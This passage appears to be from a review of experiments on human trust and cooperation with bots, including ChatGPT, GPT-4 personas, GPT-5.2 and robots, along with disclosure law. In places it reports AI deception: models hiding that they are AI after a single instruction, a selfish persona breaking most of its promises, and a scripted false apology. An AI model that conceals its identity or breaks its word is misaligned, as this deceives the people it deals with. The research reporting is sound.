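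Many of the experiments varied trust by making the system err more or less often. An unexpected error may reduce trust, but it may also surprise people and draw their attention, so the signal could reflect any of these. Hopko and Mehta also warn against applying results from one technology to another, because people judge technologies by different standards. For example, 90 per cent reliability may be acceptable in a diagnostic aid but not in a car. They excluded highly human-like machines because trust in those may be more emotional, so their review offers little evidence about robots or chatbots designed to seem human.

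### Oxytocin

Researchers associate the hormone oxytocin with bonding. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that players who moved first in a trust game sent more money to strangers after inhaling oxytocin from a nasal spray. If oxytocin increases trust specifically in social partners, researchers could use it to test which machines people treat as social. It should increase trust in a machine that people respond to as they would to a person, but not in one they regard as a tool.

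In 2017, Ewart de Visser and colleagues tested the hormone oxytocin in 84 men who received advice on a pattern-recognition task from a computer, an animated avatar or a human. Oxytocin made the men trust the avatar more and follow its advice more often, but had no such effect with the computer or the human. The researchers took this as evidence that oxytocin strengthens responses to social cues in machines.

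Two replications have failed to support the 2005 finding. Fehr, Declerck and colleagues (2020), in *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*, note that previous follow-up experiments had given inconclusive results but had left out the brief contact between players that was part of the original. They restored this contact in a large placebo-controlled experiment, in which neither participants nor experimenters knew who had received the hormone. The experiment had a better than 95 per cent chance of detecting the effect they were looking for, but they found none. Another replication, with 211 participants, also found no evidence for the effect.

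Fehr and colleagues did find a hint that oxytocin increases trust among people who are normally distrustful and have had no contact with the other player, but they had not planned this analysis, and the result could easily have been chance. In *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues registered their plan in advance and tested the idea in an anonymous trust game with 359 distrustful men. Oxytocin increased trust by about 15 per cent. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the failed replication, so they were not simply defending the original claim.

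These experiments remove much of the reason for believing the avatar result, although they did not involve machines and so do not directly refute it. If oxytocin does not generally increase trust in strangers, it can't serve as a simple test of whether people trust a machine as they would a stranger. The avatar result also fits the original theory poorly, because under that theory oxytocin should have increased trust in the human adviser too. The evidence is one effect, on one of three advisers, in a fairly small group of men, so it would need a much larger replication, preferably one that also measured how trusting participants were beforehand.

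Oxytocin might instead affect how readily people see social meaning in things. In *A human tendency to anthropomorphize is enhanced by oxytocin* (2015), an experiment with 60 women, the hormone strengthened the tendency to anthropomorphise. That could explain why an effect would appear with the avatar, which was ambiguous, but not with the computer or the human. But this experiment was also small, and seeing a machine as more human does not necessarily make people trust it more.

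Recent work with a robot suggests that oxytocin may even be linked to caution. Ayaz, de Visser and Krueger (2026) combined oxytocin with wearable brain imaging to study how young men respond to a humanoid robot that makes mistakes, and reported a link between the hormone and heightened watchfulness. They add in *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* that oxytocin's effects depend on context, uncertainty and perceived threat. They used only one robot design, and their sensor reached only the front of the brain. They have not yet tested whether the robot could regain trust by admitting its mistake or apologising.

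## Does telling people that their partner is a bot reduce cooperation?

Telling people that their partner is a bot often reduces cooperation, though not by much. In two large studies of the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 7 to 10 percentage points less when they believed that a bot was making their partner's choices. When people didn't know whether they faced a human or a bot, they behaved as if their partner were human. A designer could therefore increase cooperation by hiding a bot's identity, but this would mislead people, and EU law has largely forbidden it since August 2026.

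The issue drew public attention in 2018 because of Google Duplex, a voice assistant that books restaurant tables by phone and imitates human hesitations such as "um". Critics called it deceitful, and Google said Duplex would identify itself to the people it called.

### A bot that people took for a human

In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) varied both whether a partner was a bot and whether people were told it was. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, about half with another person and half with a bot. In each half, they told some participants the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite, so 180 people believed that a human was a bot and 160 believed that a bot was a human.

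The bot used S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. Participants cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with the bot and 41 per cent with a human, averaged over both descriptions of the partner. The bot did better mainly because cooperation between people declined during the game, while cooperation with the bot held steady.

Believing that their partner was a bot lowered people's cooperation by about 10 percentage points. People cooperated more with a bot than with a human when they thought the bot was human, but less when they knew it was a bot. That gap closed only late in the game, when cooperation between people had fallen to the same level. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, takes this to mean that people can respond to a partner's actions without feeling obliged to reciprocate.

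Experience did not correct the bias. The gap was not statistically significant in the first round, but it was in the second and third, and it lasted through all 50 rounds. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human, but this made essentially no difference.

However, S++ behaved somewhat differently with people who knew it was a bot. Its initial target is the payoff from mutual cooperation. When people defect, it lowers that target and becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation, and the target fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. Their defections may therefore have made the bot less cooperative, giving them less reason to change their minds. So the lasting gap is weaker evidence of stubborn prejudice than it first appears.

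A small laboratory study found a similar gap with a language model. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, had 30 people play 50 rounds against each of three opponents, described as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. All three were in fact GPT-4 Turbo. Participants cooperated 54 per cent of the time with the supposed human and about 48 per cent with each of the others. Most of the difference came from the 15 men, who are too few to show whether men and women differ in this respect.

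Telling people that their partner is a bot does not always reduce cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos found no drop in cooperation with a known AI once people could chat with it, and *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that an AI label made no detectable difference to cooperation in groups whose members saw only anonymous totals.

### When ChatGPT decides on someone's behalf

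Bots can also make decisions for a person, such as by negotiating for them. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this with 3,552 people. Of these, 2,905 played five two-player games in which an early version of ChatGPT could decide for one of the players, who still received the earnings. In one version, chance determined whether ChatGPT took over. In another, the player chose whether to delegate. In both, the other player gave two answers, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT. In a third version, the player delegated secretly, and the other player gave a single answer without knowing who was deciding.

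The table shows how people behaved when they knew who was deciding.

| Decision | Human decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: made the most common choice | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
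| Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All seven differences are statistically significant, though the last is very small. Some probably reflect doubt about what ChatGPT would do. In the coordination game, each player names one of five planets and both earn more if their choices match, so nobody can gain by being selfish. People still made the most common choice less often with ChatGPT than with a human, and participants who found ChatGPT's decisions harder to predict behaved more differently toward it.

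Their doubts were partly justified. ChatGPT rarely named the planet that people chose most often, and it returned little in the trust game. But it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so people who expected it to defect there were wrong. Average earnings in those two games were higher when ChatGPT took part, even though people treated it less well.

These results differ from those of Karpus and colleagues, whose first players trusted an AI as much as a human but whose second players exploited it. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, the gap between humans and ChatGPT was larger among first players, and second players returned only slightly less to ChatGPT. One likely reason is that a person received ChatGPT's earnings, which von Schenk and colleagues found makes people more generous. Participants also decided for a human and for ChatGPT side by side, which may have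 encouraged them to treat the two differently.

People who had used ChatGPT before showed about the same drop as those who had not. Personalising ChatGPT with seven questions about its user, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, did not reduce the drop either.

### When any partner might be a bot

In the secret version, participants treated the unknown partner much as they treated a human in every game. Dvorak and colleagues used an index to measure how much participants' choices contributed to the players' earnings. The index was 0.65 when participants knew their partner was ChatGPT, 0.69 when they knew it was a human and 0.71 when they didn't know which it was. The last two values did not differ significantly.

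This is surprising, because participants expected others to delegate, and players did so in 41 per cent of cases. If people had weighted their behaviour toward humans and ChatGPT by that rate, the index would have been about 0.67. They may have given the partner the benefit of the doubt, or not thought about ChatGPT, since nobody asked them to give it a separate answer.

Players delegated slightly less often when the other player would know, doing so in 38 per cent of cases. Secrecy increased delegation from 51 to 55 per cent for the decision to send money in the trust game, and from 24 to 28 per cent in the stag hunt. Players may have expected worse treatment if the other player knew, which would fit other evidence of hostility to people who use AI. Those who didn't delegate had to write a short justification for their choice, but this can't explain the difference because it applied whether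 or not the other player would know.

The other 647 people in the study tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. From the decisions alone, they did better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56 per cent of the time. Written justifications helped them in four of the five games, because ChatGPT's were more technical than people's. Newer models may be harder to identify this way.

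### Should designers hide a bot's identity?

The argument for concealing a bot's identity is that disclosure can make both sides worse off by reducing cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that people who cooperated more with the bot tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58). They give the example of a help desk, where someone who distrusts a competent bot may wait a long time for a human.

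Disclosure can have a much larger effect on sales. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, analysed sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that they would be talking to a bot cut purchases by more than 79.7 per cent. Customers who knew were curt with the bot and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic.

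But a customer who hangs up on a sales bot may be better off, whereas two players who stop cooperating both earn less. Disclosure can also protect people by making them less compliant. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots persuaded people less when a notice disclosed their intent to persuade.

The main argument for disclosure is that people are entitled to decide how to deal with a machine, and can't do so if they believe it is a person. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues accept that hiding a bot's identity without people's agreement would violate their autonomy and dignity. But a bot can't ask for permission to pass as human, because the question would reveal what it is. People would instead have to agree in advance to a general policy of letting bots deceive them in some situations.

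The researchers compare such a policy to blind auditions, in which musicians play out of the jury's sight so that prejudice doesn't affect the result. They acknowledge that blind auditions also make hiring fairer, whereas nobody needs to be fairer to a machine. Also, the jury knows that it can't see the musician, but someone speaking to a hidden bot may not know that any information is missing. A closer equivalent would be to tell people that their partner might be a bot. Dvorak and colleagues did this in their secret version, and cooperation didn't fall.

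That result may not last if hidden bots become common. Suppose people cooperate 56 per cent of the time with a known human and 49 per cent with a known bot, and 40 per cent of partners are bots. With disclosure, cooperation averages 53.2 per cent. Without disclosure, people who think each partner has a 40 per cent chance of being a bot, and adjust their behaviour accordingly, would cooperate with everyone 53.2 per cent of the time. Hiding the bots would then leave average cooperation unchanged, but people would cooperate with bots 4.2 percentage points more often and with humans 2.8 points less often. Hiding bots raises the average only while people underestimate how many of their partners are bots.

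This gives some support to the worry that hidden bots would make people treat one another worse. People already sometimes mistake humans for bots. *Are you an AI?* (2026), a study of crisis counselling, reports that the share of conversations in which clients suspected the use of AI rose from 0.8 per cent in June 2024 to 2.6 per cent in March 2025. Counsellors usually spent part of the conversation reassuring these clients that they were talking to a human, but only 55 per cent of the clients they reassured became less suspicious. Slow, repetitive or impersonal replies also raised suspicion, so hidden bots elsewhere are not the only possible cause.

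### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design the AI systems they provide so that people know they are interacting with an AI. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), and later amendments postponed only some other obligations in the article. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

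The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the duty as requiring that people receive the information by the first interaction at the latest. This rules out disclosing later in the conversation, which Luo and colleagues found to weaken the effect on sales. A general notice that a website uses AI isn't enough either, so a company could not satisfy the duty by warning customers that any of its staff might be a bot.

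Under the guidelines, AI agents should also disclose whom they are acting for. Naming a human beneficiary could reduce the loss of cooperation that occurs when people learn their partner is a bot.

Companies need not inform people when it is obvious that they are dealing with AI, which the Commission limits to cases that leave almost no doubt. One of its examples is an internal assistant for trained employees who know that they are using AI. The agent on the accountant's team might therefore need no label when it works with her, but it would have to identify itself as AI if it wrote to a supplier. If she reviewed its draft and sent the email herself, nobody would have to tell the supplier that AI had drafted it. Another exception covers systems that the law authorises for investigating crime.

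The Commission also expects a system to disclose what it is when someone asks. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that this is a weak safeguard by itself. In a survey of 503 people in the UK, 63 per cent said they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. When the researchers asked people in 49 countries what they would say to find out, only 31 per cent of the replies were direct questions. The 17 text models tested answered direct questions honestly between 8 and 92 per cent of the time. After a single instruction to conceal their identity, even the best answered honestly less than 30 per cent of the time.

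Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve US states that require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI (*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Washington's will also prohibit these chatbots from expressly telling any user that they are human. From 1 January 2027, a second New York law will bar developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human to children (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, October 2026). All twelve companion laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots used for business purposes, so they would rarely apply to a bot that negotiates a contract or shares office work.

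## Can conversation and fair play bring cooperation up to the human level?

In most of the experiments described so far, people could not talk to the bot. When they can, they often cooperate with it as much as with another person, even though they know it is a machine. But the bot also has to play well. In an experiment with 1,152 students, some bots reached agreements with people about equally often, but students treated them very differently depending on what the bots did next. Students often took advantage of the bot that always kept its word.

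### How talk helps people cooperate

Economists call messages sent before a game cheap talk, because they are free to send and not binding. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cheap talk should make no difference to players who care only about money. They earn more by defecting whatever the other player does, so they have no reason to keep a promise to cooperate or to believe one. Talk can help more in a repeated game, where even selfish players can benefit from agreeing to cooperate if another round is likely enough.

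Anwar and Georgalos list three ways talk helps people in practice. Suppose the accountant and a colleague each have to check half of a long spreadsheet, and either could skimp and hope the other catches the errors. They can agree on a plan, so neither has to guess what the other will do. They can make promises, which many people feel bound to keep even if nobody can enforce them. And if one misses a deadline, an explanation may stop the other from skimping in return.

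Talking has a large effect on cooperation between people. *If it Looks like a Human and Speaks like a Human* (Maggioni and Rossignoli, 2021) cites a 1995 meta-analysis by David Sally, in which communication influenced cooperation more than group size, group identity or the reward for defecting did. Daniel Balliet confirmed the strong effect in a 2010 meta-analysis.

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, showed that a machine can benefit from talk without being fluent. Their algorithm, S#, added talk to S++, the program that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues later used without conversation. According to Anwar and Georgalos, S#'s pre-programmed phrases roughly doubled mutual cooperation and brought human-machine pairs to about the level of two humans. Crandall and colleagues tested S# with people in only five repeated two-player games, and left larger groups and games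 with hidden information to later research.

### One chat with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos tested whether free conversation with a language model works as well. Of the 234 participants in the October 2026 version of their experiment, 126 chatted and played with GPT-5.2, 54 played with it without chatting, and 54 chatted and played with each other. Everyone knew whether their partner was an AI or a person. Each participant played seven repeated games, each with a new person or a fresh copy of the model with no memory of earlier games. After every round, there was an 80 per cent chance of another.

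The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. The threshold for cooperation is therefore

(37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35,

far below the actual continuation probability of 0.8. Against a partner who plays Grim, cooperating throughout is worth 30/0.2 = 150 points on average, and defecting throughout is worth 37 + 0.8 × 17/0.2 = 105.

Even a player with serious doubts about the partner has reason to cooperate. Suppose the partner plays Grim with probability p and otherwise always defects. Someone who plays Grim against a constant defector earns nothing in the first round and 17 in each later one, worth 68 in total, while defecting from the start is worth 85. Playing Grim is the better choice when

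150p + 68(1 − p) ≥ 105p + 85(1 − p), which rearranges to p ≥ 17/62, or about 0.27.

So a selfish player should start by cooperating if they think the partner is more than 27 per cent likely to do the same.

| Partner and chat | Participants | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each game | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 85% |
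| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 76% |

A single chat before the game raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and people were already cooperating more in the first round. Chatting before every round added less than one point.

GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in about nine out of ten games or more, with or without chat, so the increase came from the people. They had a financial reason to cooperate all along, but without chat they didn't know how the model would play. In the chat before a game, about 98 per cent of the model's messages stated a rule it would follow, and half stated tit for tat. People who could not chat seem to have partly learned how the model would play from experience. Both players cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds in their first three games and 52 per cent in their last three.

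Further conversation seems to help more when both players are human. In 2024, Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler used the same payoffs with human pairs. One chat before each game raised cooperation from 26 to 79 per cent, and chatting before every round raised it to 90 per cent. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use the extra chats to repair cooperation, whereas GPT-5.2 rarely caused a breakdown that needed repair. The human had defected first in more than four out of five cases where cooperation with the model broke down.

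With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with a human. This difference is on the edge of statistical significance, and it shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The result gives no sign of a machine penalty, but it doesn't show that chat removed one. Anwar and Georgalos had no group in which people played each other without chat, so there may have been no penalty in this game even without it. The 26 per cent from Dvorak and Fehrler can't substitute for that missing group, because the computer in their game reversed one move in ten at random, which made cooperation riskier.

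The students who chatted with GPT-5.2 were in Lancaster, while those who played it without chat or played each other were in Birmingham. Differences between two groups of British students are unlikely to explain a 35-point effect of chat, but they could explain the 8-point gap between partners. People also had 120 seconds to chat with the model before each round, to allow for its slower replies, but only 40 seconds to chat with a human.

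### Do people keep score with an AI?

Two people who both cooperate in every round may be following different rules. One may be ready to retaliate, while the other would cooperate whatever happened. Anwar and Georgalos estimated how common such rules were from people's choices. They started with six candidates, including always cooperating, always defecting, tit for tat and Grim. Each rule predicts what a player will do in each round, and the method assumes that players depart from their rule by mistake with probability γ. If someone's choices match a rule in m out of n rounds, the probability of those choices under that rule is

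(1 − γ)^m × γ^(n − m).

With an error rate of 10 per cent, a person's ten choices are 81 times more likely under a rule that matches nine of them than under a rule that matches seven. The method then searches for the mix of rules that makes everyone's choices together most likely.

Without chat, an estimated 40 per cent of people always defected against GPT-5.2 and another 40 per cent played Grim. Chat almost eliminated constant defection. Among people who chatted with a human before every round, the most common strategy was tit for tat (40 per cent), and only 15 per cent cooperated unconditionally. Among those who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation (also 40 per cent), and none appeared to play tit for tat. People thus seem to base their cooperation on a human partner's earlier moves but not on an AI's.

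However, these rules differ only in what a player does after someone has defected, so a player who never meets a defection behaves the same way under all the cooperative ones. Only 16 per cent of rounds with the model came after a defection. The difference in unconditional cooperation was also not quite statistically significant, though the difference in tit for tat clearly was. Among people who chatted only once per game, the most common rule was Grim, which never forgives. The apparent unconditional cooperation may therefore largely reflect that GPT-5.2 gave people few reasons to retaliate.

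Conversations with the model were also more elaborate. When people wrote to each other, the typical message was two words long. Nearly half of their messages contained a promise about the coming round, and only 3 per cent stated a rule for the game. When people chatted with GPT-5.2 before a game, 21 per cent of their messages stated a rule. They may have been copying the model's style, since it wrote long messages about strategy.

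Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants kept at least 94 per cent of their promises to cooperate if the partner did, but carried out only half of their threats to punish defection. These figures mainly describe how GPT-5.2 behaved, because they combine its messages with people's, and it wrote about 544 of the 558 threats in the group that chatted every round. People in that group followed 22 of the 26 rules they stated, which is too small a sample to show whether people keep their word to an AI.

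### Selfish, fair and always kind partners

One-shot games provide much better evidence on promises. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, had 1,152 students in three Chinese cities play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each time with a new partner. The partner was either another student or GPT-4, and both sides sent two messages before choosing whether to cooperate. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 80 and the other earned 10. Half of the students knew whether they were playing humans or machines, while the others knew only that their partners could be either.

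The researchers instructed GPT-4 to adopt one of three personas. The cooperative persona was to care about both players' earnings and the partner's feelings, and the selfish persona only about its own earnings. The fair persona was to value fairness and the partner's earnings, but to put its own interests first. The researchers did not tell the model whether to cooperate or keep promises under any persona.

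The table covers students who knew what kind of partner they had. The last column compares their cooperation with that of students who played other students.

| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements students broke | Agreements the partner broke | Students' cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76% | 45% | 45% | (baseline) |
| Fair GPT-4 | 88% | 57% | 10% | 4 points lower |
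| Cooperative GPT-4 | 81% | 68% | 0% | 17 points lower |
| Selfish GPT-4 | 80% | 79% | 72% | 27 points lower |

Only the fair persona came close to the human level. It fell 4 points short, which could easily be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a true gap of up to 13 points.

Students cooperated with the fair persona about as often as with other students, but the machine penalty remained in promise-keeping. They broke 57 per cent of their agreements with the persona, compared with 45 per cent of those with other students. The totals were similar because they reached more agreements with the persona. By these figures, students made and kept an agreement in about 38 per cent of rounds with the fair persona and 41 per cent of rounds with a human.

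### Why did constant kindness fail?

The cooperative persona never broke a promise, yet students broke more than two thirds of theirs to it. This is puzzling even if people care only a little about machines. Suppose, as in the earlier trust game, that a student values each point for the partner as much as w of their own. If the partner cooperates, the student should cooperate when

70 + 70w ≥ 80 + 10w, or w ≥ 0.17.

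If the partner defects, the condition is

10 + 80w ≥ 40 + 40w, or w ≥ 0.75.

Kindness requires the least sacrifice when the partner is certain to cooperate. If the students had cared equally about all three personas, they should have cooperated most with the cooperative one. They must have cared less about it, or felt that taking advantage of it was more acceptable.

Distrust can't be the reason, because students rated the trustworthiness of the cooperative persona at 2.4 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.5 for the fair persona and −0.6 for other students. They also liked the cooperative persona best, but thought it less intelligent than the fair persona or a human. Like the second players in the experiment by Karpus and colleagues, many of them exploited a partner they trusted.

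Wang and colleagues argue that the fair persona did better because it behaved as people do: it cooperated but stopped when others did not. Experts who read its reasoning thought it broke promises mainly to avoid a loss or to avoid earning less than its partner. Students who played with it also gave the highest estimates of how often others in their group had cooperated. Among those who played with the cooperative persona, some expected others to return its kindness and some expected them to exploit it. A student who thinks everyone takes advantage of a machine may feel free to do the same. However, students gave these estimates after playing and may have assumed that others behaved like them.

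The suggestion by Karpus and colleagues that a program's kindness creates no obligation fits less well here. Students rated the cooperative persona higher than both the fair persona and other students on its ability to act and take responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with seeing it as a mere mechanism.

The comparison between personas is also weak because, among the groups who knew what they were playing with, the students paired with the fair persona were in Xi'an, while all the others were in Kunming. Some of the difference in cooperation may therefore come from differences between the students. In the half of the experiment without labels, cooperation with the fair persona was only 4 points higher than with the cooperative one, which could be chance. Cooperation with the fair persona and with humans differed by only 2 points in that half, and both groups of students were in Xi'an.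 The evidence that a fair bot can match a human is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does better than a cooperative one.

Wang and colleagues found that students cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises. But the agents' personas also differed in what they wrote and how they reasoned, so the experiment does not show that breaking promises increases cooperation.

GPT-5.2 in the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos was also kind, and people cooperated with it in 84 per cent of rounds. But it played the same person repeatedly, so it could retaliate. It usually did, often after a warning. Without chat, its retaliation lasted 2.4 rounds on average, longer than people's. Always defecting against a tit-for-tat player in that game would earn 105 points instead of 150. Defecting against Wang and colleagues' cooperative persona earned 80 points instead of 70 every time, and the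 two never played again. GPT-5.2 therefore succeeded with something closer to fairness than to constant kindness, and self-interest alone could have produced much of the cooperation. This fits the success of tit-for-tat programs in the older experiments that March reviewed.

*When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) reports a six-round experiment that varied the partner's identity and conduct independently. When the partner proposed cooperation in the first round, 80 to 90 per cent of participants cooperated too. Across the rounds, about 60 to 80 per cent kept proposing cooperation and following through if their partner, human or AI, did the same. Participants cooperated less with an AI that did not cooperate, even though it could also talk. An opening proposal can start cooperation, but whether it continues seems to depend on the partner's conduct.

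### Promises and apologies from robots

A promise might also work before the partner has done anything. Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, tested this with 162 students in Pisa. The student could end the game with €5 for each player or leave the decision to the partner. The partner could then take €14 and leave the student nothing, or take €10 and roll a die that paid the student €12 unless it landed on one. A roll earned the student €10 on average, so trusting the partner was worth more than the certain €5 if the partner was more than 50 per cent likely to roll.

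The partner was a lifelike humanoid robot called FACE, a light-emitting box with a voice, or the actress who had recorded the voice for both machines. Before the student chose, the partner either promised to roll or said something that wasn't a promise, such as "Good luck!" Students trusted the robot in 80 per cent of cases, the box in 77 per cent and the actress in 60 per cent. The actress may have seemed odd, because she had to keep her face blank and wear the robot's hair and clothes.

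Across all partners, 78 per cent of students trusted after a promise and 68 per cent after an empty message, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of this size. Promises seemed to work better if students saw the partner as human-like. Among those students, a promise raised trust in the actress from 53 to 86 per cent and trust in the robot from 85 to 100 per cent, but made no difference with the box. Each figure comes from only 10 to 15 people, though, and students rated how human-like the partner was after the game, so their choice may have influenced the rating.

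Maggioni and Rossignoli studied whether talking can repair cooperation. Students in Milan first played one round of a prisoner's dilemma online with an unknown partner. The researchers had fixed the partner's cooperation rate at 50 per cent. About a week later, the students came to the laboratory, met their partner and learned the result. The partner was either a PhD student or NAO, a small talking humanoid robot. If the first round had not ended in mutual cooperation, half of the partners commented on the result before the second round.

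The comment depended on how the two had played. If the partner had defected while the student cooperated, the partner apologised and claimed to have pressed the wrong button. If the student had defected while the partner cooperated, the partner complained. If both had defected, the partner expressed disappointment and suggested cooperating next time.

| Partner | Cooperated in round two without a comment | Cooperated in round two after a comment |
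|---|---|---|
| NAO robot | 38% | 63% |
| Human | 56% | 74% |

The comments increased cooperation with the robot at least as much as with the human. Students cooperated slightly more with a robot that commented than with a human who did not, though they may have cooperated less with it than with a human who also commented. That 11-point gap could be due to chance, but it grows to about 17 points and becomes statistically significant once the analysis accounts for students' first-round choices.

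About 305 students made a second choice after a failed first round, and about two thirds of them were in the situation calling for an apology, so the result is mainly about apologies. An apology also implies that the partner will cooperate next time, and students may have responded to that prediction. Maggioni and Rossignoli could not tell whether the comments made the robot seem more human or just reminded students that cooperation was the decent choice.

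People may sometimes be less willing to accept a robot's attempts to restore cooperation than a human's. In their small experiment without chat, Jiang and colleagues also found that people accepted such attempts more readily if they believed their partner was human.

NAO's apology for a slip of the finger was also scripted, and the slip never happened. Maggioni and Rossignoli measured the apology's effect on only one further choice, so their experiment doesn't show how often such an excuse would work. Wang and colleagues' results with the selfish persona suggest that it would soon fail. The persona talked students into agreements about as often as other students did, but it broke 72 per cent of those agreements, and students cooperated with it least of all.

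## Which features of the bot and of the person change the response?

People give more to bots they think can feel, and trust bots more if they think the bots can plan and control themselves. Making a bot seem more human in other ways can make people more sympathetic to it, but in the largest experiment people entrusted no more money to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. The clearest difference among people is between countries. Americans exploited an AI much more often than they exploited a human, while an experiment in Japan found no clear difference. Age, experience with AI and personality seem to matter less, although few experiments have tested them well.

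### Can it feel, and can it plan?

Mind perception is how people judge what another mind can do. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner showed that these judgements vary along two dimensions, experience (the ability to feel) and agency (the ability to plan and act). People think adults have plenty of both, children have some experience but limited agency, and machines have some agency but almost no experience.

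Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, tested whether perceived experience and perceived agency affect different kinds of behaviour. They expected experience to matter for generosity, because kindness is wasted on something that can't feel, and agency to matter for trust, because a partner must be able to plan and act to repay.

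In the main experiment, 730 Americans played one-shot dictator and trust games with six robots. Participants saw only a picture of each robot's face, and the faces ranged from plainly mechanical to fully human. They then rated each robot's ability to feel and its ability to act for itself. In the dictator game, robots that seemed more able to feel received more, and ratings of this ability accounted for 91 per cent of the variation between pictures. In the trust game, ratings of the ability to act for itself accounted for 65 per cent.

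These very large percentages come from comparing six averages, one for each picture. The published significance levels are exactly what a regression on six points would give. One person's rating of a robot probably predicts that person's gift much less well. Perceived experience also rose with how human the faces looked (a correlation of 0.99), so the results can't show which of the two made people generous.

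One face looked almost but not quite human, and people found it unpleasant, a reaction known as the uncanny valley. It seemed more able to feel than the next most mechanical face, but slightly less able to act for itself. People transferred less to it, especially in the trust game.

Oudah and colleagues then ran an experiment with 150 new participants, keeping the robot's picture the same but changing its description. They described the robot as able or unable to feel pain, and as able or unable to plan actions and exercise self-control. People gave more in the dictator game to robots described as able to feel pain, and sent more in the trust game to robots described as able to plan. Each effect held whether or not the robot was said to have the other ability. Using a more human-looking picture in a repeat of the experiment made no detectable difference. This is better evidence of cause and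 effect, although 150 people are too few to show how large the effects are, and some may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see.

The trust game result is a good reason to distinguish trust from generosity. If people had sent money in that game largely out of kindness, robots that could feel should have received more there too. The amounts people sent in the two games were also only weakly correlated (0.26 at most).

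The two dimensions might also explain why Zhou and colleagues found a gap in generosity but hardly any in trust. Someone who thinks a machine can plan but can't feel has a reason to trust it but little reason to give it anything. Oudah and colleagues could not test this, because all the partners in their study were robots.

Believing that a language model has experiences may also affect trust in its advice differently from believing that it is intelligent. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguished these beliefs in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, the two beliefs did not predict trust in the same way.

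### Facial expressions and friendly play

Oudah and colleagues suggest giving machines facial expressions where people need to treat them generously. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, in *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, tested such expressions in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Business students played with an on-screen character that they believed was either a computer agent or another student's avatar. In both cases, the same program controlled the character, defecting in the first round and then playing tit for tat.

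Some characters smiled after mutual cooperation and looked guilty after exploiting the student, while others showed the same two expressions the other way round. Students cooperated in 69 per cent of rounds with the first kind and 55 per cent with the second, so a character's expressions can change how people respond to the same strategy.

De Melo and colleagues found that friendly expressions raised cooperation from 55 to 73 per cent with supposed humans and from 54 to 64 per cent with agents. Only the increase with humans was statistically significant, but the two increases did not differ significantly from each other, and neither did overall cooperation with humans and agents. These data don't establish the researchers' conclusion that people cooperate more with a human than with an agent that shows the same expressions.

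The researchers also excluded the third of the 126 students who had not seen both a smile and a guilty look. The character kept a neutral face whenever a student defected, so students who defected every time were excluded, and the cooperation rates are probably too high. The researchers report that including everyone gives the same pattern.

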